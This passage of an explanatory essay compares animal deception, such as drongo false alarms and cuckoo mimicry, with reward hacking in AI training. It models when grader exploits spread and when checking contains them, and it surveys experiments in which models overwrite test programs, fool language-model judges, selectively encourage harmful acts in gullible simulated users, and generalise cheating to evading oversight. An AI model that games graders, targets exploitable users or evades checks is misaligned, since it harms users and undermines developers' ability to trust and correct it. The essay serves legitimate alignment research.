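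Cuckoos exploit this readiness in other species. A female common cuckoo lays her eggs in other birds' nests, and her call resembles that of a sparrowhawk, which hunts the adult birds. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) played recordings to oriental reed warblers in two populations that cuckoos had parasitised to different degrees. In both, the warblers left their nests more often when they heard female cuckoos than when they heard male cuckoos or doves. A warbler that stayed might save its brood from a cuckoo, but it would sometimes expose itself to a real hawk.

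A listener usually has a third option, which is to look around before deciding. Suppose it loses 0.2 units by looking and, if the predator is real, another 10 on average from the delay. The table gives the average loss for each response, with the smallest in bold.

| Alarms that are false | Flee at once | Look first | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **1** | 5.2 | 50 |
| 86% | **1** | 1.6 | 14 |
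| 95% | 1 | **0.7** | 5 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.21 | **0.1** |

If a monkey can look up to check an alarm, it should flee immediately only when no more than 92% of alarms are false, instead of 99%. A caller that wants an empty platform gains nothing if the monkey only looks up, so the deception fails at a rate of false alarms well below the one at which listeners should ignore the call. Mimicry is limited in a similar way when a bird can taste a butterfly without swallowing it.

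Capuchins behave roughly this way. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, report that listeners are less likely to run from hiccups when the group is competing for food than at other times, but about as likely to become watchful. Under the table's invented values, they would still flee at 86%, so either looking is safer for a capuchin than the example assumes, or a capuchin loses more by fleeing from a pile of bananas.

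### How receivers discount a signal

If scepticism limits deception, receivers should trust a signal less as it becomes less reliable. In *Why not lie?* (2014), Polnaszek and Stephens described a controlled test of signalling with pairs of blue jays in neighbouring cages. In each trial, red lights visible only to the sender showed which of two states, "true" or "false", held. The sender hopped to one of two perches, and the receiver chose a perch in response. The receiver got food if its choice matched the state. In some trials the sender also got food for a match, while in others it benefited when the receiver made one particular choice, whatever the state. The experimenters could make signalling take more effort by forcing the sender to fly back and forth first.

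When both birds wanted the same outcome, senders were honest whether or not signalling took effort. When their interests conflicted, senders often lied if signalling took little effort and lied much less if it took a lot. Receivers followed the signals more often when the signals were more reliable.

Whether a signal is informative can depend on how much the sender loses by producing it. Suppose the sender gains 1 from being believed in the "true" state and 0.6 from being believed in the "false" state. If signalling loses it less than 0.6, the sender benefits from signalling in both states, so its signal carries no information. If the loss is between 0.6 and 1, the sender benefits from signalling only in the true state. If the loss is above 1, the sender does best to stay silent.

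Polnaszek and Stephens took their results as support for the handicap principle. In *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (2015), Számadó and Penn admired the experiment but rejected that reading. Zahavi had argued that receivers trust a signal because they can see that it is wasteful, but the receiving jays could not see the sender's flights. Grafen's version requires signalling to be more costly for low-quality animals, but the flights were the same in both states. A cost imposed only on false signals should also have kept the birds honest. Számadó and Penn also objected that hopping between perches for food pellets shows what jays can learn, not how a costly signal would evolve. In *Why are signals reliable?* (2015), Polnaszek and Stephens settled on the more modest position that costs can be necessary for honesty but are not always.

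The dispute is about what keeps senders honest, so it does not undermine the experiment's results on receivers. Receivers' learning matters here because deception loses its value quickly only if misled jays change their behaviour within days or weeks.

Wild animals can be selective about what they stop believing. In 1988 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth published playback experiments with vervet monkeys, which give a "wrr" call when they see another group. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's wrr when no other group was there, and listeners gradually stopped reacting. The listeners then reacted just as weakly to the same monkey's "chutter", which sounds different but also refers to another group, so boredom with a repeated sound would not explain the result. Their distrust did not extend to other callers, or to the same caller's warnings about a different danger.

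A Siberian jay that intrudes on a neighbouring territory may give a false warning of a perched predator to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The birds fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger.

Capuchins seem to use the situation to judge which alarms to ignore. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt provoked true alarms with dummy ocelots and snakes, among other things, and compared them with false alarms recorded at the banana platforms. The two kinds sounded almost identical, and monkeys that were not competing for food reacted equally often to recordings of each. The monkeys must therefore discount a hiccup call because they hear it while competing for food. Lying may not be the cause, because hungry monkeys in a crowd may pay less attention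 to every kind of signal.

Such scepticism is not universal. Golden snub-nosed monkeys also give more apparently false alarms when competition for food is high, but *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found that listeners reacted most often in those conditions. The call may be a general sign of alertness or distress, in which case listeners would have less deception to detect.

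The limit on deception therefore applies separately to each class of signals that receivers distinguish. False hiccups at a platform can make capuchins wary of hiccups at platforms while alarms elsewhere keep their full effect. Vervets judge a call by how often that caller has been wrong about that kind of event. A deceiver can keep most of its credibility by switching to a class of signals that receivers still trust.

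### Changing the call

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, deceives other animals with its voice. Flower and two colleagues studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert for *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (2014). Drongos follow other animals, such as meerkats and pied babblers (another bird), and warn them of approaching predators, which lets them spend less time on watch and more on finding food. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take what the animal drops as it flees. Stolen food makes up 23% of a drongo's intake by weight.

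Drongos in this population used 51 types of call in false alarms. Six were their own and 45 were copies of other species' alarms. Each bird had between 9 and 32 types, and the average was 17.

To test whether variety helps, the team gave 22 babblers food and played each of them three alarms at 20-minute intervals. When all three alarms were the same, either a drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's, the babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third alarm than after the first. When the third alarm was of the other type, they stayed away from their food as long as they had after the first. In a separate experiment with 20 babblers, imitated alarms kept the birds from feeding longer than the drongo's own alarm did.

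Wild drongos make use of this. In 151 observed repeat attempts to rob the same target, the drongo changed its call 74% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence, since a drongo choosing at random among 17 equally common calls would change 94% of the time. Two other findings are better evidence: drongos were more likely to change calls after a failed attempt than after a successful one, and after a failure they stole food more often if they changed. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, but the playback experiment supports them by showing that the change of call itself affects listeners.

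A drongo can give more false alarms if it uses several types of call. Suppose babblers hear ten true alarms a day of each type and flee from a type as long as no more than 80% of its calls are false. A drongo with one type can give 40 false alarms a day before babblers stop fleeing from it, and a drongo with five types can give 200. This advantage depends on babblers judging each type separately, because if they judged all five together, a drongo could give 200 false alarms with a single call. It also depends on starlings and other species continuing to give true alarms of each type.

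Flower and his colleagues point out that the tactic may eventually fail, because targets might get used to a drongo's whole repertoire, and the playbacks lasted only 40 minutes at a time. They add that a species able to recognise individual drongos could learn to ignore all the calls of a bird that had deceived it, as the vervets did with wrrs and chutters. This would favour drongos that disguised their identity, which imitating a starling may already partly do.

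It is less clear why drongos match their calls to the victim's species. A drongo that could imitate a particular species did so more often when stealing from that species than from others. Yet babblers reacted no more strongly to imitations of their own alarm call than to imitations of a starling's. The team suggests that copying the victim may be a useful rule of thumb when a bird steals from many species and the credibility of each alarm keeps changing.

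### Changing the disguise, the moment or the victim

Most mimics cannot change their appearance, but Isabelle Côté and Karen Cheney reported in 2005 that the bluestriped fangblenny can switch its cleaner-wrasse colours on and off. In later experiments by Cheney and colleagues, only the smaller fangblennies took on those colours when a young cleaner wrasse was present. On reefs with more young cleaners, a larger share of fangblennies wore the disguise. In their other colours, fangblennies resemble different species that they swim among.

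Switching lets a fangblenny avoid the disguise where it would work badly. As a result, the number of mimics follows the number of cleaners within a fish's lifetime, even before conspicuous cheats die or go hungry. Deception can then stay below the limit on every reef because the deceivers adjust, and an observer might see few failed attacks even though the limit affects their behaviour.

A species whose members have fixed colours can still use several disguises. Females of the African swallowtail *Papilio dardanus* have several forms that copy different distasteful butterflies. The number of mimics protected in each form depends on the numbers of its own model species. In the earlier example, 1,000 animals of one model species could protect about 3,300 mimics. If a second, equally distasteful species has 500 members, a form that copies it adds room for about 1,650 more. The limit on each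 form is as strict as before, and no single butterfly can escape it by switching forms.

Timing can help a deceiver that has only one signal. After mating, male Formosan squirrels give a call that sounds the same as their alarm for ground predators, and listeners respond as if a predator were near. Wheeler notes that this probably makes the female less likely to mate with another male soon afterwards. A male that gives false alarms only after mating benefits greatly from each one, and the squirrels around him may still hear mostly true alarms over the season.

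Finally, a deceiver can look for inexperienced victims. The cleaner-mimicking blenny *Aspidontus taeniatus* can no longer fool fish that it has bitten several times, but young fish keep arriving on the reef. If 100 arrive each month and each is bitten three times before it learns, the blennies there can get 300 bites a month from newcomers. Two blennies would get 150 each and ten would get 30 each, so the deception still becomes less rewarding as it spreads. But the limit here is the number of inexperienced fish, so doubling the number of real cleaners would not give the blennies more bites unless it also made the young fish slower to learn.

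## When would rarity limit a strategy that exploits training feedback?

Mimics lose their protection as they spread because receivers change how they respond to the signal. In AI training, the grader is the receiver, good work is the honest signal, and an exploit is the mimic. For instance, a program that only returns the expected answers for the test cases passes the same automatic test as one that solves the problem.

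Butterflies evolve as a population, whereas training usually changes a single policy. However, the policy's probabilities can be treated as shares of a population, which *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls population-policy equivalence. If a model exploits the test on 5% of its attempts, exploits make up 5% of the population of attempts. Scores replace survival, since training makes behaviour that scores above average more likely.

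The comparison is weakest for the receiver. A bird that avoids too many edible mimics goes hungry, so it benefits from changing its behaviour. Passing a bad program has no effect on an automatic test, which stays the same unless its developers change it.

### Exploitable tasks and actual exploits

The exploitable share is the fraction of training tasks on which an exploit would fool the grader. The exploit rate is how often the policy uses the exploit. An exploit might work on half of all tasks while the policy never uses it, or on only 2% of tasks while the policy uses it whenever it would work.

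The counterpart of the mimic share is the fraction of high-scoring outputs that are exploits, which differs from both of these figures. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks are exploitable, and honest work succeeds 60% of the time. A policy that exploits all 200 and works honestly on the rest produces 200 successful exploits and 480 honest successes, so 29% of its high scores come from exploits. If it exploits only 20 of the 200, that fraction falls to about 3%, although 20% of the tasks are still exploitable.

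A grader's measured accuracy can therefore change even if the grader does not. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with a fixed grader that wrongly accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly all the wrong answers it received, because the models had learned to give wrong answers within that distance.

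### Cheating everywhere or only where it works

Consider a policy that uses an exploit on every task. Compared with honest work, it gains g on each exploitable task and loses l on each of the others. If s is the exploitable share, cheating everywhere pays on average when

sg − (1 − s)l > 0,

which is true when s is greater than l/(g + l).

Suppose honest work scores 0.6 on average, and the exploit scores 1 where it fools the grader and 0 elsewhere. Then g = 0.4 and l = 0.6, so cheating everywhere outscores honest work only if more than 60% of tasks are exploitable. Mostly reliable feedback rules out this kind of exploit. The formula resembles the predator's threshold, but here the policy's own cheating does not change s, so an exploit that outscores honest work at the start does not lose that advantage by becoming common.

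The threshold is lower on hard tasks because honest work scores less on them, so cheating gives up less. If honest work scores 0.1, cheating on every task scores higher once more than 10% of tasks are exploitable.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report results that fit this pattern. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some of the judges accepted a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. After the researchers taught the model to produce such strings occasionally, exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. A string that fools the judge half the time is therefore accepted more often than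 the average answer to a hard problem, but less often than the average answer to an easy one.

A policy that can recognise exploitable tasks has no such threshold. It cheats on those tasks and works honestly on the rest, so its average gain is sg, which is positive whenever s is above zero. If 1% of tasks are exploitable and g = 0.4, the average gain is only 0.004 per task, but no losses on the other 99% of tasks offset it.

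A policy can gain from cheating even if it doesn't recognise exploitable tasks perfectly. Suppose 2% of tasks are exploitable and the policy cheats on 90% of them. With g = 0.4 and l = 0.6, it still gains if it mistakenly cheats on fewer than about 1.2% of the other tasks. At that point, 60% of the tasks on which it cheats are exploitable. The earlier threshold still applies, but to the tasks on which the policy cheats instead of to all tasks.

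Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, only 2% of whom would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbots learned to give it to those users while treating the others properly, using clues in the users' descriptions to tell them apart. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators on average. Hiding information about the grader can therefore force a model to use an exploit on everyone or not at all, and mostly reliable feedback discourages using it on everyone.

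Some exploits affect a model's behaviour only on the tasks where they apply, even if the model makes no effort to recognise those tasks. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give the example of a model that is always motivated to pass faulty tests. This motivation affects its behaviour only when a faulty test is present, so the model loses nothing on other tasks.

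### When the grader stays the same

To see how an exploit spreads, take a set of tasks on which the policy exploits the grader with probability x and otherwise works honestly. Let e be the exploit's average score and h that of honest work. The policy's overall average is xe + (1 − x)h. In the replicator equation, the standard description of selection in evolutionary game theory, a type grows in proportion to its share and to how far it is above the average. The exploit rate therefore changes at a speed of

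x[e − xe − (1 − x)h] = x(1 − x)(e − h).

Both x and 1 − x are positive whenever the policy uses both behaviours, so the sign of e − h alone determines whether x rises or falls. With a fixed grader, neither e nor h depends on x. An exploit that scores better than honest work therefore becomes more common until the policy uses it every time, and one that scores worse disappears.

Suppose e = 0.9 and h = 0.6. An exploit that starts at a rate of 1% reaches 50% after about 15 units of time and 99% after about 31. The second half of the rise takes as long as the first because the grader does not resist the exploit more as it becomes common.

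Real training follows this equation only approximately. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents it as the limit of certain learning rules as their steps become very small, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives a training rule for neural networks from the same connection. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, note that ordinary gradient ascent, which moves a model's parameters in the direction that raises its score fastest, gives a slightly different result. For two behaviours, their equations imply a speed of

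2[x(1 − x)]²(e − h).

Under this rule, the exploit's frequency changes in the same direction as under the replicator equation, but much more slowly when the exploit is rare. The speed is about a fiftieth of the replicator equation's at an exploit rate of 1%, and half of it at 50%. Even the exploit's growth relative to its own frequency speeds up at first as it becomes more common. This is positive frequency dependence, whereas a mimic's advantage shrinks as it becomes more common.

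Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that when a policy mixes any number of fixed behaviours under a fixed reward, the best-scoring behaviour takes over. They tested this on a small language model trained to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered one set of questions correctly and refused the other, and Bob did the reverse. When they then trained the model only on the questions Alice answered correctly, it came to answer as Alice almost every time.

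In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for graders that make random errors. They studied group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which a model answers each task several times and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. In their formal model, wrong answers die out if the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and take over if it does the reverse. How common wrong answers are affects only how fast this happens. For example, if a grader passes 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, its errors slow learning, but wrong answers still die out.

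That result is less reassuring about exploits because it treats all wrong answers alike. A grader might pass only 5% of wrong answers overall but 90% of those containing a particular phrase. Egashira and colleagues found that random errors mostly delayed learning, whereas errors that consistently favoured wrong answers could stall learning or make performance collapse.

Honest work can also improve during training. If its score, h, rises from 0.6 to 0.95, an exploit that scores 0.9 begins to disappear. How common the exploit is matters here only because a policy that nearly always exploits a task makes few honest attempts to learn from.

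A fixed grader can still produce a frequency-dependent limit if its rule compares outputs with one another. Developers sometimes add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, to keep a model's output varied. Suppose the bonus is 0.6 times the fraction of the other answers that differ. At an exploit rate of x, the exploit then scores 0.9 + 0.6(1 − x) on average and honest work scores 0.6 + 0.6x, so the two scores are equal when x is 75%. Gao, Shi and colleagues proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) that GRPO weakens such a bonus by subtracting the group's average score. By their formula, the exploit rate at which the two balance rises to 79% in groups of eight. In groups of two, the bonus has no effect and the exploit takes over.

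This limit is closer to what Falk and colleagues call basic rarity than to deception failing as it becomes common. The bonus favours whatever is uncommon in the group, honest or not, and the grader is no harder to fool when exploits are common.

### When the grader responds

Now suppose developers thoroughly check a fraction *a* of outputs and give any exploit they catch a score of zero. Honest work still scores 0.6, and the exploit scores 0.9(1 − *a*) on average. The two scores are equal when developers check a third of outputs.

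If the checking rate is constant, the exploit disappears when developers check more than a third of outputs and takes over when they check less. To produce a stable mixture, checking must increase with the exploit rate. Suppose developers check at twice the exploit rate, so that a = 2x, up to a maximum of 100%. The scores are then equal when

0.9(1 − 2x) = 0.6,

which gives x = 1/6. The table shows the exploit's score under each arrangement, again with invented figures. Honest work scores 0.60 throughout.

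| Exploit rate | No checks | 25% checked | 40% checked | Checks at twice the exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 16.7% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Outcome | Exploit takes over | Exploit takes over | Exploit disappears | Exploit settles at one in six |

Only the situation in the last column resembles the case of birds and mimics. There, an exploit does well while it is rare because few checks take place, and its success leads to more checks.

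Egashira and colleagues tried something close to constant checking by replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. In a case where the faulty grader alone made performance collapse, using the perfect grader every tenth step only slowed the collapse, while using it every second step prevented it. This is consistent with a threshold between the two rates. But in most cases the exploit persisted. The model learned to combine correct reasoning with the pattern that fooled the faulty grader, which earned reward from both graders.

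The more steeply developers increase checking as an exploit spreads, the rarer the exploit is when it settles. If they check at ten times the exploit rate instead of twice, it settles at 1 in 30 outputs instead of 1 in 6. In both cases they end up checking a third of outputs, because exploits and honest work score the same at that rate.

A similar problem in game theory is the inspection game, in which citizens decide whether to break a rule and inspectors decide whether to look. As *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains, the inspectors' payoffs determine the equilibrium rate of violations, while the citizens' payoffs determine the rate of inspection. If catching one exploit justifies at most six checks, checking is worthwhile only when more than one output in six is an exploit, so the exploit rate settles at one in six.

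Whether a harsher penalty reduces exploits depends on how developers decide how much to check. Suppose a caught exploit scores −0.9 instead of zero. Developers who check only when checking is worthwhile would need to check a sixth of outputs instead of a third, but the exploit rate would stay at one in six. If they kept to the rule of checking at twice the exploit rate, the exploit rate would fall to one in twelve.

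The limit also depends on how reliably checks detect exploits. If checks catch only half of the exploits they examine, checking at twice the exploit rate lets exploits rise to one in three. If they catch fewer than a third, the exploit outscores honest work even when developers check everything, and the limit disappears.

Some developers already use graders that change during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model looks for exploits in the outputs that training is reinforcing and proposes penalties for them. The system drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it. The grader therefore responds both when an exploit appears and when it disappears, as a bird does, and an old exploit might return after its penalty is dropped.

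A permanent correction keeps the exploit's score below that of honest work, so the exploit dies out instead of settling at a stable frequency. Frequency still matters if developers correct only the exploits they notice, because an exploit can then persist while it is too rare to attract attention.

Updating the reward model during training can limit exploitation in practice. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics began to exploit a fixed reward model around step 120, and its accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% while its training scores rose towards the maximum. Accuracy did not collapse when the reward model learned alongside the policy. *CoRe* (2026) reports a similar result in video generation, where the gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew under a fixed reward but stayed near zero under one that kept learning.

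These comparisons show that an adapting grader can restrain exploits, but not that it does so through a balance like the one in six. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that adaptation is not enough if the policy and the grader settle on a better-hidden exploit. The biological counterpart is a mimic so accurate that predators cannot detect it even when they look more carefully.

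### Exploits that training never finds

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it. If the policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, a run of 76,800 outputs has a 7% chance of containing it. In Rad and colleagues' equations, behaviour that starts with a probability of zero can never spread, however well it would score.

A rare exploit earns as much reward per use as a common one, but it may be used so seldom that training ends before it spreads. Mimics do not have this disadvantage. A mimetic pattern must first arise by mutation, but it gives its best protection to the first butterflies that carry it.

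In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, rarity kept exploits from taking hold. When the researchers did not teach their model any exploits beforehand, exploits appeared only five times in one run of 76,800 answers, and none took hold, although the judge was easy to fool. In the runs where an exploit did take hold, it had first been rewarded in between 234 and 804 answers. In all 12 runs on hard problems where an exploit took hold, the first to do so had the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it after being taught the exploits but before training against the judge, and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit to take hold in only 6 of the 12. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one of the exploits by rule, and the product identified the first to take hold in three.

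When fewer tasks are exploitable, the barrier is higher even for a selective exploit. If training samples 256 outputs per step, 2% of tasks are exploitable and the policy tries the exploit on 1% of those, the exploit appears about once in 20 steps. Mostly reliable feedback can therefore delay a selective exploit without removing its reward advantage.

A rare exploit can also spread because it tends to accompany good work. Egashira and colleagues tested graders that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. Initially rare phrases usually became rarer if they tended to occur in wrong answers, but those that tended to occur in correct answers could spread along with the correct reasoning until they were common enough to exploit.

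An exploit's rarity offers little protection once a policy has found it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges hidden preferences, such as favouring answers that praised themselves. In two of eight settings, the policy never exploited the preference, which the researchers attributed to the rarity of the behaviour. In five of the other six, the behaviour became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of taking hold.

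### Why a rare success counts for more

GRPO usually divides each answer's distance from the group's average score by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives a rare success extra weight. Suppose one answer in a group of eight scores 1 and the rest score 0. The successful answer is 0.875 above the average of 0.125, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 raises this to 2.65. If four of the eight succeed, each is 0.5 above the average, and the division raises this only to 1.

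According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), division makes the update from a single success nearly three times as large in a group of eight, and up to ten times as large in groups of 64 to 128. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a successful exploit had about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones, where more of the other answers also succeeded. An exploit can therefore spread quickly once it has been sampled on a hard task.

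The standard deviation is never negative, so dividing by it cannot turn a gain into a loss within a group. But it can change the result across tasks by giving some groups more weight than others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight in large groups as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the task. A task with a 5% success rate therefore has 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

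Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards on each task matters when a policy cannot tell which tasks are exploitable. Suppose honest work succeeds on 5% of attempts at exploitable tasks and 50% of attempts at other tasks, while a rare exploit always works on exploitable tasks and never on the others. Without the division, the exploit spreads only if more than 34% of tasks are exploitable, but with it, 19% is enough.

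## What have training experiments shown about exploits of mostly reliable feedback?

In theory, mostly reliable feedback discourages a policy from cheating on every task, but not from cheating only on the tasks where it works. Williams and colleagues tested for this selective cheating in 2024 with simulated users, and later studies have tested for it with automatic graders.

### A small minority of exploitable users

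Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already avoided most harmful advice. In one setting, simulated users said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. A language model playing the user then rated the chatbot's reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle.

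When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few cycles. When most users instead rewarded sound advice, the chatbot learned to encourage only the minority who rewarded encouragement. This effect showed little sign of weakening as the minority shrank, even to 2% of users. At first the minority's descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the chatbot also learned to target them without that hint, as long as the two groups' descriptions differed in some way.

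This result shows neither negative nor positive frequency dependence. The team varied how many users the chatbot could exploit, not how often it exploited them, and a user's approval did not depend on what the chatbot had told anyone else. The users also never learned to avoid the chatbot, whereas a reef fish that a blenny has bitten several times learns to keep away.

The harm was also hard to find because it was rare. After training with 2% exploitable users, the chatbot scored the same as before on standard tests for toxic language and flattering agreement with users. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved chatbots' scores on such tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

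The users were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward such advice, but its main result requires only a few who would. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from exploitable users.

A later study shows that some errors in feedback go unexploited. In 2026 Zhang trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that the weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Rewards for faulty programs did not grow over 800 training steps, probably because the faulty programs had no common feature that the model could learn to reproduce, whereas the chatbot could recognise its targets from their descriptions.

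### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random grader errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right, from systematic ones, which also depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular phrase. A policy may therefore learn to trigger systematic errors.

In Rad and colleagues' formal model, the effect of random grading errors depends mainly on J, the grader's chance of accepting a correct answer minus its chance of accepting a wrong one. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A lower J slows learning but does not reverse it unless J falls below zero.

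Lv and colleagues tested this in 2025 by reversing the grades on a fraction of mathematics questions. When the grades on 40% of questions were reversed, J was 0.2 across the whole set. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the grades were correct. When the grades on half the questions were reversed, J was zero and the model did not learn.

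Grading errors harmed other models more. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the grades, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. In programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, a model trained with a grader whose J was 0.3 scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on which kind of error was more common, compared with 20.8 when the grader made no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random errors lowered scores by up to 30.7 points, but they had left out a common safeguard against large updates, which may explain part of the loss.

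Qwen's tolerance of noisy grading may also have more to do with the model than with noisy grading in general. When Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completely random rewards, its score on the same test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test questions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

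None of these results on random errors shows frequency dependence. A wrong answer's chance of passing depends neither on its type nor on how many other wrong answers the policy gives.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a model trained with a correct grader solved 85.6% of problems. When the grader also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model solved only 0.6%. When the grader accepted answers beginning with "Certainly" instead, the model solved 64.3%. The loss depended on how much a phrase improved an answer's chance of passing and how often the model used it at the start of training. The model didn't exploit a phrase that fooled the grader only half the time.

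A policy can also learn to avoid a systematic error. When the same group's grader rejected correct answers written in English, the model switched to Chinese. In both cases the grader kept favouring the same feature no matter how common it became, so neither result shows frequency dependence.

### How far exploits spread under a fixed grader

Developers often train a policy on scores from a reward model, a learned grader that predicts people's preferences. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), when the reward model stays fixed, the policy's score almost always keeps rising, while its true quality improves at first and then often declines. In some later experiments, a single exploit took over almost completely.

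Gupta and Joshi describe several such exploits. In work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), a language-model judge accepted openings such as "Thought process:" as correct answers, and 94% of the policy's outputs came to consist of that phrase. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems against another language-model judge. Performance collapsed in five of ten runs, and in most of these the policy settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. The judge was equally easy to fool in the other five runs, so the outcome depended partly on whether the policy happened to find an exploit.

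Khalifa and colleagues (2026) examined how a model first learns an exploit. Their models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. The team first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then used reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the examples also learned to cheat, but their true performance stopped improving rather than collapsing. In the models that learned to cheat, cheating peaked at 80–90% of attempts.

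The 1.2% is the share of examples with cheating, not the models' initial rate of cheating. But it shows that some models can learn to cheat from very little exposure, and it fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits failed to spread when the policy rarely produced them. Removing the cheating examples prevented the models from inheriting the behaviour.

Cheating can decline during training and then rebound. In experiments by Wu and Tang (2026), models could overwrite the program that evaluated their code. They failed at first and cheated less for a while, but later they succeeded and cheating increased. One model, Phi-4-mini, eventually cheated on 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. The rebound was most likely when honest work seldom earned a reward.

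Cheating declined early in such a run because the first attempts did not work at all, and it would have declined at any frequency. Someone who saw only this part of the run might wrongly conclude that cheating had become less rewarding as it spread. Cheating later rose to almost 100%, so the run gives no sign of negative frequency dependence.

Positive frequency dependence is harder to rule out. GRPO can reinforce honest work only when a group of answers includes some. If the policy cheats on 90% of attempts, a group of eight has a 57% chance of including at least one honest attempt. At a cheating rate of 99%, the chance is only 8%. As cheating spreads, training reinforces honest work less often, so the policy's honest attempts may become worse. The exploit's advantage would then grow even though its own score had not improved.

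Phi-4-mini's 1.2% does not show that this happened, because a model that cheats on nearly every attempt will solve few problems even if it could still solve many. To find out, researchers would have to block the exploit and measure how many problems the model then solves.

Methods from evolutionary biology could measure frequency dependence more directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average level into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the trait as it is passed on. The selection part depends on how strongly the trait is associated with success. For an exploit, it is proportional to the replicator equation's x(1 − x)(e − h), where x is the exploit rate and e − h is how much more the exploit scores than honest work.

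The experiment tracked features of a model's internal activity over 20 steps of training on school mathematics. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker, but the correlation could change during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applied to an exploit, such methods could show whether its advantage, e − h, shrinks as its rate, x, rises, which would be negative frequency dependence. The exploit rate alone is not enough to show this, because x(1 − x) becomes small as x nears 100%, so even an exploit with a constant advantage spreads more slowly at the end.

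### Does cheating spread to other tasks?

An exploit can become more common on tasks where training never rewarded it. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on examples of exploits that did minor harm. The models' rate of successful cheating rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating would do serious harm. Training on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight to cheat. The tasks differed in subject but had a similar structure, so the models may simply have applied a familiar pattern to new material.

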